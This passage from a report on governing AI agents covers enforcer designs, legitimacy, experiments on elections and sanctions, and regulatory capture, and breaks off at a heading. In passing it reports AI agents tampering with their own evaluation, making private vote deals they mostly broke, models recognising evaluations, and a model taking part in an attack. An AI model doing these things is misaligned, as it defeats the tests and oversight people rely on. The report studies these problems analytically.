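The best argument for this design is that no single rule-maker can impose a bad rule unopposed. Its main weakness is that the authorities may disagree, or may each wait for another to act. A firm whose agent is suspended needs to know which authority can lift the suspension, and the framework is better suited to finding imbalances of power than to answering such questions.

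Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web*, also want to preserve several sources of authority, but concentrate on the technology that would connect them. Their design has five layers:

- **Identity:** each agent has a permanent, non-transferable identity.
- **Logic and constraints:** software checks an agent against machine-readable rules before anyone deploys it.
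- **Adjudication:** a decentralised system settles disputes at machine speed.
- **Market and policy:** insurance, audits and disclosure give operators reasons to behave well.
- **Portability:** an agent's permissions, records and past judgments stay with it when it moves between platforms.

Portability would stop a sanctioned agent from escaping its record by changing platforms, but a mistaken suspension would also apply on the new platform. Every platform that relied on the suspension would need to receive and accept the correction.

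### The agents themselves

Chaffer and colleagues also discuss decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. A DAO puts many of its rules into smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that carry out their terms automatically. Members propose changes and vote on them, and some members let AI agents vote on their behalf.

Agents might write useful rules for work they understand better than people do, and they could revise those rules quickly. But the ExploitGym agents developed conventions and used them partly to tamper with their own evaluation. Two selling agents could just as easily adopt a rule that protects a cartel. The penalties Llama-3-70B chose in the restaurant game were apparently too small.

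Giving every agent a vote lets an operator gain votes by making copies, while allocating votes by token holdings gives richer members more influence. Chaffer and colleagues also ask whether the token holders who delegated their votes, the organisation or the wider community is responsible when an agent votes badly. Rule-makers would have to settle that question before they could set a sanction for misusing a vote.

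### Törnberg's seven principles

Törnberg proposes seven principles for any institution that governs AI agents, rather than choosing one designer. He illustrates them with MoltJournal, a scientific journal for AI research agents that implements five of the seven.

| Principle | What it requires | Among the five in MoltJournal |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal provision of collective goods | Those who use a shared resource contribute to it | Yes |
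| Accountable and contestable authority | Decision-makers give reasons, and others can challenge them | Yes |
| Functional differentiation | Jobs that need different standards or create conflicting incentives stay separate | Yes |
| Epistemic pluralism and independence | Judges work independently and, where possible, use different models | Yes |
| Institutionalised criticism and correction | Challenges can lead to the revision of past judgments | Yes |
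| Human direction and delegated autonomy | People set goals and acceptable risks, and agents choose their methods | No |
| Institutional learning and adaptation | People monitor the effects of rules and revise them | No |

Contestable authority means that nobody holds power permanently. In Törnberg's example, an AI editor keeps its position only if it performs well. The journal records each decision with its justification, and an independent appeal can overturn it. Törnberg acknowledges that editors might conform to score well, and that promoting those with the best records could concentrate power among established evaluators. Appeals could also repeat the original bias, for instance if the appeal judge runs on the same model as the editor.

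Separating functions keeps one decision from distorting another. Journals have traditionally judged whether a finding is sound and whether it is important at the same time, which has made it hard to publish sound but unexciting results. Törnberg would accept any finding that meets the standard of evidence and use importance only to rank it. An enforcer could similarly decide whether an agent broke a rule before deciding how serious the breach was. It could also keep rule-writing separate from appeals, since a body that hears complaints about a threshold it set has to admit a mistake whenever it upholds a complaint.

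Törnberg reports no test results for any of the principles. He designed and runs MoltJournal, so an independent evaluation would be valuable. He proposes experiments in which matched populations of agents do the same work under different rules.

Existing experiments provide only indirect evidence. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, agents abused a reporting system that had no hearings. This suggests that contestable authority matters, but testing it would require comparing the same institution with and without appeals. The simulated market separated detection from punishment, but the experiment had no version that combined them. The two principles missing from MoltJournal's five are also the ones that most directly concern who sets and revises the rules.

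### One bad threshold under three designs

Suppose the weather service has 900 honest agents and 100 rule-breakers, as in the earlier example of false alarms, and the enforcer suspends each flagged agent's access for a day. If the enforcer switches to the threshold that catches half of all breaches but wrongly flags 20 per cent of honest agents, it catches 50 rule-breakers a day instead of 25 but suspends 180 honest agents instead of 45. If a suspension costs an honest agent's firm $300, the 135 extra mistakes cost honest firms $40,500 a day.

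**If the weather service writes the rules,** its staff can restore the old threshold as soon as they accept that there is a problem, but getting them to accept it is difficult. The suspended firms can complain, but nobody can make the service act. It might even prefer the stricter threshold, because suspending more agents reduces the load on its servers. The staff could also reverse the correction just as quickly.

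In a regulatory market, a private regulator sets the threshold. Suppose all the firms use the same regulator, and the government requires it to catch at least 40 per cent of breaches. The regulator can't restore the old threshold, which caught only 25 per cent, but it can add a review before each suspension. If the review overturns four out of five false alarms and no correct findings, the number of honest agents suspended falls to 36 a day, and the regulator still catches half of all breaches. It doesn't need permission to add the review, because the government set the required outcome and let the regulator choose the method. Firms could also switch to a regulator with a better detector.

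If no method can reach 40 per cent without suspending many honest agents, the problem is the government's target. Only the government can change the target, and switching regulators won't help, because every regulator has to meet it. The government could have avoided some of this trouble by also setting a maximum for wrongful suspensions, as the Chinese standard does for wrongful refusals.

In a DAO, a member proposes restoring the old threshold, the members vote, and a smart contract puts the result into effect. The outcome depends on whether suspended agents can vote. If they can't, only members the threshold hasn't harmed that day decide, and they get faster service while others are suspended. If they can, the voters include rule-breakers who would like a weaker detector. AI agents could vote within minutes, but that would leave their operators little time to notice what the agents were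 voting for.

The table shows how much a delay could matter. The times are assumptions for illustration, since each design could have faster or slower procedures.

| Who makes the change | Assumed delay | Extra honest suspensions in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| The weather service | 1 day | 135 |
| The private regulator | 7 days | 945 |
| The DAO's members | 10 days | 1,350 |
| The government, if its target is at fault | 180 days | 24,300 |

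Changing the threshold doesn't correct the records of agents already suspended. If a past suspension leads to a harsher penalty next time, the enforcer has to reverse each mistaken suspension. The enforcer can't delete entries from an append-only log like the simulated market's, so it has to add a new entry that cancels the old one. An appeal can do this for a single agent, but an amendment should specify what happens to the records of all the agents already suspended.

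### Suspending a rule in an emergency

A slow amendment does less damage if somebody can pause the suspensions while the discussion continues. The weather service's staff could do this immediately. In a regulatory market, the licence would need to specify whether the private regulator or the government has this power. In a DAO, the smart contract will keep suspending agents until a vote changes it, unless it includes a way to pause it and specifies who may do so.

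Pausing the rule also helps the 100 agents that are breaking it. An operator that expects a pause whenever complaints rise could have its agents file complaints to trigger one. A narrower power would pause the penalty but keep the detector running, so that the enforcer could still sanction confirmed breaches later. This would be risky for breaches that cause immediate, irreversible harm. For those, the enforcer may need the power to stop agents first and hear their operators afterwards.

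Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues warn that emergency powers can outlast the emergency when states respond to a crisis by introducing AI systems, such as contact-tracing apps or expanded predictive policing. They suggest sunset clauses, which end a measure automatically on a set date, and independent boards that can revoke it earlier. They also want states to report publicly on how they use such systems. The same safeguards would suit an enforcer. For example, a single official might be allowed to pause a threshold for three days, after which it would come back into force unless it had been changed through the normal procedure.

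Hadfield and Clark warn that after a serious accident, legislators may come under pressure to write the detailed rules they had left to private regulators. If firms expect this, they have less reason to cooperate with a private regulator whose rules may not last.

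## What makes an enforcer legitimate

The weather service can cut off any agent within seconds because it controls the servers. This gives it power over the agents' operators, but not necessarily the right to use that power. An enforcer is legitimate in the normative sense if it has a right to rule, and in the sociological sense if the people concerned accept its rule as rightful.

Acceptance by operators and the right to enforce are different kinds of legitimacy, and an enforcer can have one without the other. Suppose a forecasting service keeps its forecasts fast by suspending farmers' agents first whenever traffic is heavy. Most other operators might be happy with this, but their approval wouldn't give the service a right to treat farmers that way. A regulator with a sound legal mandate and fair hearings might still meet resistance from operators who suspect it of favouring local firms.

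### Who is entitled to a justification

Operators have the most obvious claim to a justification, because they lose money when an enforcer suspends their agents. They need to know which rule their agent broke and how to contest the finding, not just that suspensions keep the service running.

The sailors and farmers who rely on the forecasts also have a claim, and their interests may conflict with the operators'. An operator would want a hearing before any suspension, while a sailor waiting for a storm warning would want the service to stop a flood of requests at once.

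People in other countries may have had no say in the enforcer's rules. Chaffer and colleagues compare AI agents to ships, which maritime law has long treated as liable in their own right because their owners might be distant or unknown. Suspending an agent similarly affects a foreign operator without involving a court in the operator's country. This makes enforcement easier, but it doesn't explain why the operator should accept the enforcer's judgment.

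One answer is to give outsiders a right to challenge decisions even if they have no vote. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of non-domination, which means that nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere arbitrarily in other people's lives. The test is whether the people affected can in practice challenge, review and override decisions. With such a right, a foreign operator could contest a suspension but would still have no influence over the cap on requests.

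### Four grounds for a right to rule

An enforcer might claim a right to rule because voters authorised it, its procedures are fair, it does the job well, or operators agreed to its rules. But if it suspends an AI agent in two seconds, nobody has time to vote, hold a hearing, consult an expert or ask for consent. Its claim therefore has to depend on what people did before the suspension and what they can do afterwards.

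A legislature can authorise the rules in advance, but this authority weakens as others fill in the details. Rost considers the EU's AI Act the most democratically authorised of six arrangements, yet rates its legitimacy as "strained", partly because standards bodies without a similar mandate write the technical specifications. Similarly, a parliament might vote for "fair access" to the weather service while an engineer chooses the threshold that determines who loses access.

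*Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'* (Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça, 2026) proposes that people stay involved after the vote by defining and recording the objectives of AI agents and by leading the audits. It warns that using more algorithms to supervise existing ones leaves less and less room for human action. The proposal would leave a record that elected representatives could examine, although it wouldn't make a two-second decision democratic.

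Fair procedure normally requires a hearing before the penalty. An enforcer that acts fast has to impose the penalty first, which is easier to defend when the penalty is reversible. A one-day suspension that ends on appeal is therefore easier to justify than deleting an agent's memory.

An enforcer can also point to its results, but it may choose which ones to publish. In the earlier example, the looser threshold caught twice as many rule-breakers and suspended four times as many honest agents. An enforcer that reported only the first figure would look successful. Even excellent results don't determine who should rule. Rost cites the political theorist Robert Dahl, who argued that the authority of democratic processes doesn't come from competence alone. The weather service may be the best judge of its servers' capacity, but that doesn't give it the right to choose between harbour masters and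 farmers.

Consent is the best source of legitimacy when an enforcer must act quickly, because an operator can accept the rules months before a suspension. Rost describes how states accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency in exchange for civilian nuclear technology. But states can withdraw their consent by leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 90 days' notice, as North Korea did in 2003. Consent also means little if an operator can't do business without the only weather service, and it doesn't bind the sailors, who never consented.

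Operators might let their agents accept the rules for them, but an agent's vote is weak evidence of what its operator would accept, because agents' choices can depend heavily on presentation. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) describes a simulated fishery in which agents wrote laws as computer code, previewed the effects and voted. The same law to exile a member passed 8 per cent of the time when the preview immediately named the victim, and 55 per cent when the law deferred the removal until a future crisis.

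### Fuller's requirements for law

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller set out eight requirements that rules must meet to work as law. The table applies them to the simulated market, in which the Oracle detects collusion and the Controller imposes sanctions.

| Rules should be | Does the simulated market comply? |
|---|---|
| General | Yes. The same rules apply to both firms. |
| Public | Yes. Anyone can read the manifest. |
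| Prospective | Yes, if the Controller uses the version in force when the firm acted. |
| Clear | Partly. The thresholds are exact, but "compete fairly" is vague. |
| Consistent | Partly. Diversifying brings the firms' quantities closer together, which the Oracle may treat as suspicious. |
| Possible to obey | Doubtful. A firm's relief from fines depends partly on its rival. |
| Stable | Yes during the experiment, but a growing market would need new thresholds. |
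| Applied as written | Partly. The Controller can make only the listed moves, but the Oracle doesn't measure collusion directly. |

A firm that has started competing normally could go on paying fines because of what its rival does. In the earlier example, firm 1 made 80 units of product A and its rival made 5. If firm 1 cuts its output to the competitive level of 47 and its rival doesn't change, concentration falls only from 0.89 to 0.83, still well above the limit of 0.65. Firm 1 could reach that limit alone only by cutting its output to about 17.

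The Oracle also enforces a different rule from the one the firms received. The firms must choose their quantities independently, but the Oracle opens cases when they specialise. Two firms might specialise without coordinating, since each can make one product more cheaply. If the enforcer intends to punish specialisation, the manifest should prohibit it openly.

Stability is difficult because an enforcer has to adjust its thresholds as agents join and leave. Rost describes a partial solution from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can approve in advance the range of changes a manufacturer may make to an AI medical device. Changes outside that range require a new review. The weather service could similarly announce that its cap may vary between 15 and 25 requests a minute, and give a day's notice of each change.

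Fuller's requirements don't test whether the rules serve the people they affect. A cartel could publish clear, stable rules against cutting prices and apply them exactly as written.

Chaffer and colleagues quote Fuller's description of maintaining legality as a cooperative task. People who write rules need to anticipate how others will interpret them, and interpreters need rules that make sense. The Oracle can't recognise when a threshold makes no sense in a particular case, so someone else has to do that when an operator appeals.

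### One wrongly suspended agent

Suppose an honest firm's agent sends 18 requests in a minute, below the cap of 20. A faulty counter records seven of them twice, for a total of 25. At 10:00 the enforcer suspends the agent for a day, which would cost the firm $300.

The enforcer has to notify a person at the firm of the suspension, because the agent might report only that the weather service is down. The enforcer should explain what the agent can no longer do, when the suspension ends and how to appeal.

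An enforcer needs to give its reasons in enough detail that a firm can prove them wrong. Suppose it notifies a firm that it exceeded a cap on requests, but seven of the 25 requests it recorded are duplicates. If the notice cites the cap and lists all 25 requests with their times, the firm can compare them with its own log and find the duplicates. A notice that gives only "abnormal traffic" as the reason leaves the firm with nothing to check.

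An enforcer may want to keep its detector secret because rule-breakers could otherwise evade it, or because a private company owns it. Rost discusses a similar problem with COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The Wisconsin Supreme Court couldn't verify the tool's secret method but allowed judges to use it, provided that they received written warnings and didn't treat the score as decisive. No judge weighs such a warning when a suspension is automatic, so the suspended firm has a stronger case for seeing the evidence. If publishing the method would help rule-breakers, an independent reviewer could examine it privately.

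An appeal that took three days to decide would be useless against a one-day suspension. A program could check for duplicate records within minutes, and a person could decide the harder cases within hours. In the meantime, the service could let the agent send a few requests a minute, which would limit the firm's losses without allowing much harm if the agent turned out to be at fault.

**Compensation.** Suppose a reviewer lifts the suspension at 16:00. The firm has lost a quarter of a day, or $75 if its losses are spread evenly. The enforcer should pay the firm that amount and cancel the breach on the agent's record.

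Compensation also gives the enforcer a reason to avoid mistakes. With the looser threshold from the earlier example, it would owe honest firms up to $54,000 a day, compared with $13,500 under the stricter one. But an enforcer facing large claims may hesitate to suspend agents that are breaking the rules. If the operators fund the enforcer, honest firms also pay part of their own compensation. Paying a firm $75 also doesn't help a sailor who missed a storm warning while the agent was offline.

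### Whether people obey authorities they chose

An enforcer that people see as legitimate may need to punish less, because more people comply willingly. *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans* (Baldassarri and Grossman, 2011) tested this with 1,543 farmers from 50 producer cooperatives in Uganda. The farmers played a public goods game in which one monitor had the power to sanction. Some groups elected their monitor, while others were randomly assigned one. The farmers responded more to the authority of an elected monitor.

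*The Impact of Elections on Cooperation* (Grossman and Baldassarri, 2012), a later analysis of 1,541 farmers, combined the games with data on the farmers' ordinary behaviour. It found that central sanctioning increased cooperation, and that the size of the increase depended on the political process. The participants were already familiar with elections. *Essays on Leadership Selection and Public Goods Provision in Self-Help Organizations* (Grossman, 2011) studies farmer associations of this kind as voluntary groups that choose their leaders democratically. People without that experience might respond less.

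Groups that choose a rule may also differ from groups that don't. For example, people who vote for fines may already be more cooperative. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, avoided this problem in an experiment with 276 students at Brown University, whom they divided into groups of four to play a prisoner's dilemma. Players earned 50 points each if both cooperated and 40 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 60 and the other earned 10.

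After ten rounds, the students voted on a fine that would reduce a lone defector's earnings from 60 points to 48. In some groups the computer followed the majority, and in the rest it ignored the votes and decided at random whether to impose the fine. The students knew which had happened. Dal Bó and colleagues could therefore compare students who had voted the same way and now faced the same fine. The table shows how many cooperated in the next round.

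| | Group voted for the fine | Computer imposed the fine |
|---|---|---|
| All students | 72% | 50% |
| Students who had voted for it | 82% | 58% |
| Students who had voted against it | 41% | 42% |

Students who had voted for the fine cooperated more when the vote decided the matter than when it didn't, by 24 percentage points. Among those who had voted against it, the vote made no difference at first. It did raise their cooperation in some later rounds, partly because they met cooperative players who had supported the fine. An enforcer therefore can't assume that a vote in its favor will immediately persuade those who voted against it.

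The vote may matter mostly because people need to trust each other. Even with the fine, cooperating paid off only if a student was at least 94 per cent sure that the other player would cooperate too. *The Democracy Effect* reanalyses the 2010 data with another method and confirms the result, but finds no such effect in an experiment where people's earnings didn't depend on each other's effort. A vote might therefore do more for a shared cap on requests than for a rule worth following regardless of what others do.

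People may also need a say in who punishes. *Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which cooperation failed when each person punished separately, but lasted when group members could transfer their power to punish to others. Cooperators who didn't punish gave their power to people who would. This supports consent as a practical basis for enforcement, at least when people can choose who receives the power.

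How an enforcer is funded also matters. *Punishment*, a research review, describes an experiment in Liberia in which punishment by leaders promoted cooperation when the leaders received a flat fee, but not when they profited from punishing. An enforcer that keeps the fines it collects may therefore get less cooperation from operators, even if every fine is correct.

### Elections among AI agents

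*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* tested elected authority among AI agents. Groups of five agents played 20 rounds of a public goods game, with 20 tokens each per round. One agent, the manager, could see every contribution and had 10 tokens to spend on punishments and 10 on rewards. Each token spent took three tokens from another agent or gave it three. Some groups had a permanent manager, some elected one every five rounds, and others rotated the job every round. The experiment covered six models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 3.

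Permanent managers were the most effective, followed by elected and then rotating ones. If elections gave managers more authority, as they did in Uganda, the elected managers should have done better. But every agent in these groups ran on the same model, so the voters were choosing between nearly identical candidates. Each set-up also had only five trials, with no estimate of how much they varied.

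Having any manager at all may have mattered less than it first appears. Grok 3 contributed something in 16 per cent of cases without a manager and in every case with one, but only the agents with a manager could communicate. Communication could explain most of the improvement, since Grok reached 95 per cent in a separate test where the agents could talk but had no manager.

Elections like these would be a poor basis for a right to rule, even if they improved compliance. They rarely removed anyone. Incumbents won all 27 elections in single-model groups and lost only 4 of 48 in mixed groups, where challengers split the opposing vote. Candidates also made private deals for votes. Qwen Plus offered 12 deals per 100 agent-rounds when the manager had no salary and 26 when the job paid five tokens a round. Agents kept only 18 per cent of the deals the researchers could trace.

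*PAVE* (2026) describes another experiment in which groups of GPT-4 agents with elected leaders survived longer and did better than groups without leaders. This suggests that leadership helps, but we would need to compare them with groups that had appointed leaders to tell whether the election made a difference.

### Legitimacy without moral motives

Guilt and concern for reputation sometimes lead people to obey an authority they could evade. AI agents may lack these motives, as Pierucci and colleagues assume. Chaffer and colleagues would make agents subject to sanctions through institutions and responsible people, without relying on claims about the agents' inner states. On this view, legitimacy can affect agents only through the people who run, fund and obey the enforcing institution.

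That effect could still be large, because operators decide whether to register their agents, share logs and repair faults. In the earlier example without false alarms, an enforcer that caught one breach in four needed a sanction of at least 400. If operators trust the enforcer enough to share their logs, and this doubles the detection rate, a sanction of 200 is enough. Operators who think the enforcer is unfair might hide their logs or move their agents elsewhere.

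Agents might also respond to signs of authority directly, because language models learn from human writing. Rehm found that one sentence of framing could raise the rate at which agents left the group from 2.5 per cent to 91 per cent. But reacting to wording isn't the same as recognising a rightful authority, since an agent that obeyed any message from an "elected regulator" would also obey an impostor.

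A direct test could repeat Dal Bó and colleagues' experiment with AI agents, comparing agents that voted the same way and faced the same fine but differed in whether the vote had decided on the fine. Until someone finds an effect in such a test, it is safer to design enforcers that people see as legitimate and to make sure that their sanctions work on agents that don't recognise that legitimacy.

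### When overseers understand less than the enforcer

An enforcer might be an AI system that detects patterns its human overseers can't follow. Rost's framework helps identify what would go wrong. It rates arrangements as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six dimensions, each of which Rost treats as necessary for legitimate authority. The table's third column applies the framework to an AI enforcer at the weather service, and the last column counts how many of the six arrangements were strained or failing.

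| Dimension | Requirement | If overseers can't follow the enforcer | Strained or failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Reasons that those affected can assess | Nobody can properly justify a suspension | 4 of 6 |
| Accountability | Information, a forum for questions, and consequences | The forum can't judge the answers it gets | 3 of 6 |
| Corrigibility | Power to correct or stop the system | Overseers can still switch it off | 3 of 6 |
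| Non-domination | Effective ways to challenge decisions | Operators can appeal but can't identify the error | 5 of 6 |
| Subsidiarity | Decisions at the lowest level that works | Little changes | 1 of 6 |
| Resilience | No sudden collapse under stress | A simple cap can serve as a backup | 3 of 6 |

Rost argues that legitimacy and non-domination suffer most because they depend on people understanding the system. Corrigibility and resilience depend more on good institutional design, since a regulator can shut a system down without knowing how it works.

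The ratings give this argument only modest support. Legitimacy was strained or failing in just one more case than corrigibility, and Rost was the only rater. The most capable systems also had the weakest institutions, so the ratings can't separate the effects of capability from those of poor design. Rost presents the pattern as a hypothesis for others to test.

Corrigibility may also depend more on understanding than Rost allows. Overseers need to know when to use the off switch as well as how. OpenAI's staff, for example, could have stopped the ExploitGym run in June 2026 but didn't recognise the danger.

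Publishing more information would help if the obstacle were a trade secret, but less if the enforcer behaved differently when it detected a test. Rost cites research in which frontier models recognised evaluations with nearly 80 per cent accuracy. Overseers could instead review a random sample of real suspensions. If nearly two-thirds of the suspensions were mistaken, as in the earlier example of false alarms, a sample of 20 would contain about 13 mistakes. Such a review works when the enforcer is counting requests, because a reviewer can recognise an error, but not when it is looking for a form of collusion that only the enforcer can see.

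A less capable detector, such as a fixed threshold, may therefore be preferable for suspensions, because an operator can repeat the calculation and show if the enforcer made a mistake. A more capable model could still look for subtler breaches, but it would refer them to a person, who would suspend the agent only if the evidence was convincing without the model's judgment.

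## How an enforcer is captured

A fixed threshold lets an operator check an enforcer's calculations, but a firm may have lobbied for that threshold. In the simulated market, a fined firm got no relief until concentration fell to 0.65. If the dominant firm persuaded whoever maintains the manifest to raise that limit to 0.80, it could return to good standing with 89 per cent of a product's sales instead of 77, even if the Controller applied the rules as written.

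An enforcer is captured when it comes to serve those it should restrain, or another special interest, instead of the public. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) count an outcome as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence produced it. A bad rule that nobody lobbied for is therefore a mistake rather than capture, and a firm that persuades a regulator to adopt a better rule hasn't captured the regulator.

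### Concentrated gains and scattered losses

The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries generally get the regulation they want from the state, and that it works mainly for their benefit. Part of the reason is that a few firms with a lot at stake can organise more easily than a large public whose members each have little at stake.

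Suppose the weather service is considering exempting one large firm from its cap on requests. The exemption would earn the firm $900,000 a year, but it would delay forecasts for 100,000 farmers and sailors, costing them $20 each, or $2 million in total. The firm would spend up to $900,000 to get the exemption. No farmer or sailor would spend more than $20 to stop it, and most would never hear of it. The firm may well win, even though the public loses more than twice what the firm gains.

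Stigler was mostly concerned with rules that keep out competitors. An AI developer might support an expensive testing requirement that it already meets and newcomers can't afford. Wei and colleagues use a broader definition of capture that also covers companies lobbying for weaker rules.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole added private information to the theory in 1991. In their model, a legislature relies on an agency to learn a firm's costs, and the firm can pay the agency to hide its findings. An interest group has more power when the legislature knows less about the industry. Laffont and Tirole conclude that a legislature worried about capture should reduce how much firms have at stake in the agency's decisions.

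This conflicts with deterrence, which requires large sanctions. In the earlier example, a breach gained a firm 100 and the enforcer caught one breach in four, so the sanction had to be at least 400. A firm facing that sanction would pay an inspector up to 400 to drop the case. If they settled on 200, the firm would expect to lose only 50 per breach, and breaking the rule would be profitable again. If bribes always came to half the sanction, raising the sanction to 800 would restore deterrence, but it would also double the bribe an inspector could expect.

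### Bribes in a public goods game

*Corrupting cooperation and how anti-corruption strategies may backfire* (Muthukrishna and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which people played a public goods game with a leader who could punish the other players. In one version, players could also bribe the leader, which reduced contributions to the public pot by about 25 per cent. Giving leaders more power normally increases cooperation in such games, but reduced it when bribery was possible.

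The researchers tried making leaders' behaviour more transparent and giving leaders a stake in the public pot. These remedies helped under some conditions, but they reduced contributions even further when leaders were weak and the pot offered poor returns. Players who learned that their leader was corrupt, and could do nothing about it, may have seen less point in contributing. Transparency may work better when somebody can act on what it reveals.

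A program that detects breaches cannot be bribed, but the people who set its thresholds might be. AI agents made private deals for votes in the simulated elections described earlier, so language models that act as judges may be less reliable than a fixed program.

### What experts saw in early 2024

Unlike bribery, most of the influence on AI policy is legal and hard to recognise. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts about how industry was trying to shape US rules. The experts were congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, and none was then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI.

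Experts in 15 of the interviews said companies influence regulation through agenda-setting, such as framing regulation as a threat to America's race with China. Advocacy, including private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, influence through academia in 10, companies' control of information in 9, and the social status of technology executives in 7.

Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They worried mainly about ending up with weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. The counts show which channels experts considered important, not how much those channels changed policy. The interviewers showed interviewees a list of possible channels, which may have affected their answers.

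Only four experts considered donations and gifts important at the time, though another expected them to become so.

### Campaign money

Political spending grew quickly after that. Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), raised more than $125 million in 2025, according to Fox News's *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. The table covers the 2026 elections. It combines federal records reviewed in Scripps News's *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* with Meta's plans as described in the Los Angeles Times's *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

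| Group | Prominent funders | Amount | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI; investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | $125 million raised | A single national approach to AI regulation |
| Public First Action | Anthropic, which gave half | $80 million raised | More government oversight of AI |
| Meta's two groups | Meta | $65 million announced | Influence on state elections |

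Much of the money went into one race, Alex Bores's run for Congress. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who had written a bill to regulate AI, lost in June. Sledge (2026) tracked the spending for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the two main networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores.

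Only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Their biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina, lost (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, most of the competitive candidates that Leading the Future backed also lost, but the group had given most of its money to candidates who were already likely to win.

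Wins and losses are a poor measure of what the money achieved. A donor who backs a likely winner may hope for access afterwards. A legislator who saw what happened to Bores might also decide not to write a similar bill, even if nobody had spent money against that legislator. None of this proves capture, because a single national rule could be good policy. Money for stricter rules needs the same scrutiny, since Anthropic is funding candidates who might regulate it and its competitors.

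Campaign money usually influences an enforcer indirectly, through the legislators who set its budget and goals and may also appoint the people who write its manifest.

### Control of technical information

Regulators often have to learn about an AI system from the company that built it. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described companies withholding details of their training data and publicising favourable examples of how people used their products. Companies could also answer official questions slowly or incompletely.

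An AI enforcer is especially vulnerable to capture because it needs examples of normal behaviour to set its thresholds. Suppose the weather service asks firms for logs of ordinary traffic, and the firms include many minutes in which their agents sent 25 requests, above the cap of 20. A detector calibrated on those logs would treat 25 as normal, although nobody had openly asked for a higher cap.

Companies might also overwhelm a regulator with technical material, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls "information capture". *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in public comments to US federal agencies. The researchers collected 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, leaving out very short comments and mass campaigns. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

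In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

Self-citation was common in every type of organisation, but 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for 55 per cent of it. They were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. Tran and colleagues conclude that the risk of information capture through comments comes from particular organisations that keep citing their own work, rather than from industry as a whole.

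The study is good evidence that businesses don't flood these proceedings with research. But a company's most valuable information, such as how often its safeguards fail, may be unpublished, and a comment can make claims about it without citing anything. The study also didn't cover private meetings or measure whether the comments changed any rules. Tran and colleagues cite Love's (2026) analysis of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

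### Jobs on the other side

Companies can gain inside knowledge by hiring the regulator's staff. Wei and colleagues describe how a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, took a policy job at Microsoft. Microsoft then became the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. This could be a coincidence, but it illustrates why companies value such hires. Some interviewees expected more of these hires once AI rules were in force, because the people who wrote the rules would have the most useful contacts.

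The influence can begin before anyone changes jobs, since an official who hopes to work for a company has a reason to treat it gently. The engineers of a detection program might also be looking for jobs, and they know which breaches the program misses. An operator that hired one of them could adjust its agents to avoid detection.

Banning such moves would make it harder for an enforcer to recruit experts. A policy brief from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, notes that regulators already struggle to match private-sector salaries. Temporary staff exchanges can build expertise, but they raise the same concern about divided loyalties.

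### Writing the tests

A company can also influence an enforcer by helping to write the tests that the enforcer uses. In the EU, regulators could demand safety measures, fine a developer or remove its model from the market based on the results of model evaluations, as Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) explain in the working paper *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*. A small technical choice in a test can therefore be worth a lot of money to a developer.

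Meta tested whether its Llama 3 model would comply with harmful requests, but didn't account for users removing its safeguards, which they can do cheaply through further training. A testing standard that didn't cover models with their safeguards removed would make similar models look safer than they are. A company's representative on the committee writing the standard could propose leaving out that test to save time, and the other members might not notice that the company would benefit. Paskov and colleagues propose that a vetted group of independent researchers maintain the standards instead.

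Delay can help a company as much as a lenient test can. One person interviewed by Wei and colleagues suggested that some companies might be deliberately slowing the work of AI standards bodies.

### Depending on a regulated company

METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the Hugging Face attack, even though that model had taken part in it. An enforcer would face this problem every day if its detector ran on a model from a company it regulated. The company could raise the price, withdraw the model or update it to overlook certain breaches, all without changing the manifest. Even if the company did none of this, the enforcer might hesitate to sanction a supplier it couldn't replace.

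Outside researchers may not be independent enough to catch the problem. Wei and colleagues note that universities often lack the computing power to study large models and depend on companies for it.

An enforcer can reduce its dependence by running an openly available model on its own hardware or by comparing the verdicts of models from two rival companies. It would still need developers' cooperation to examine unreleased models.

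### Buying votes

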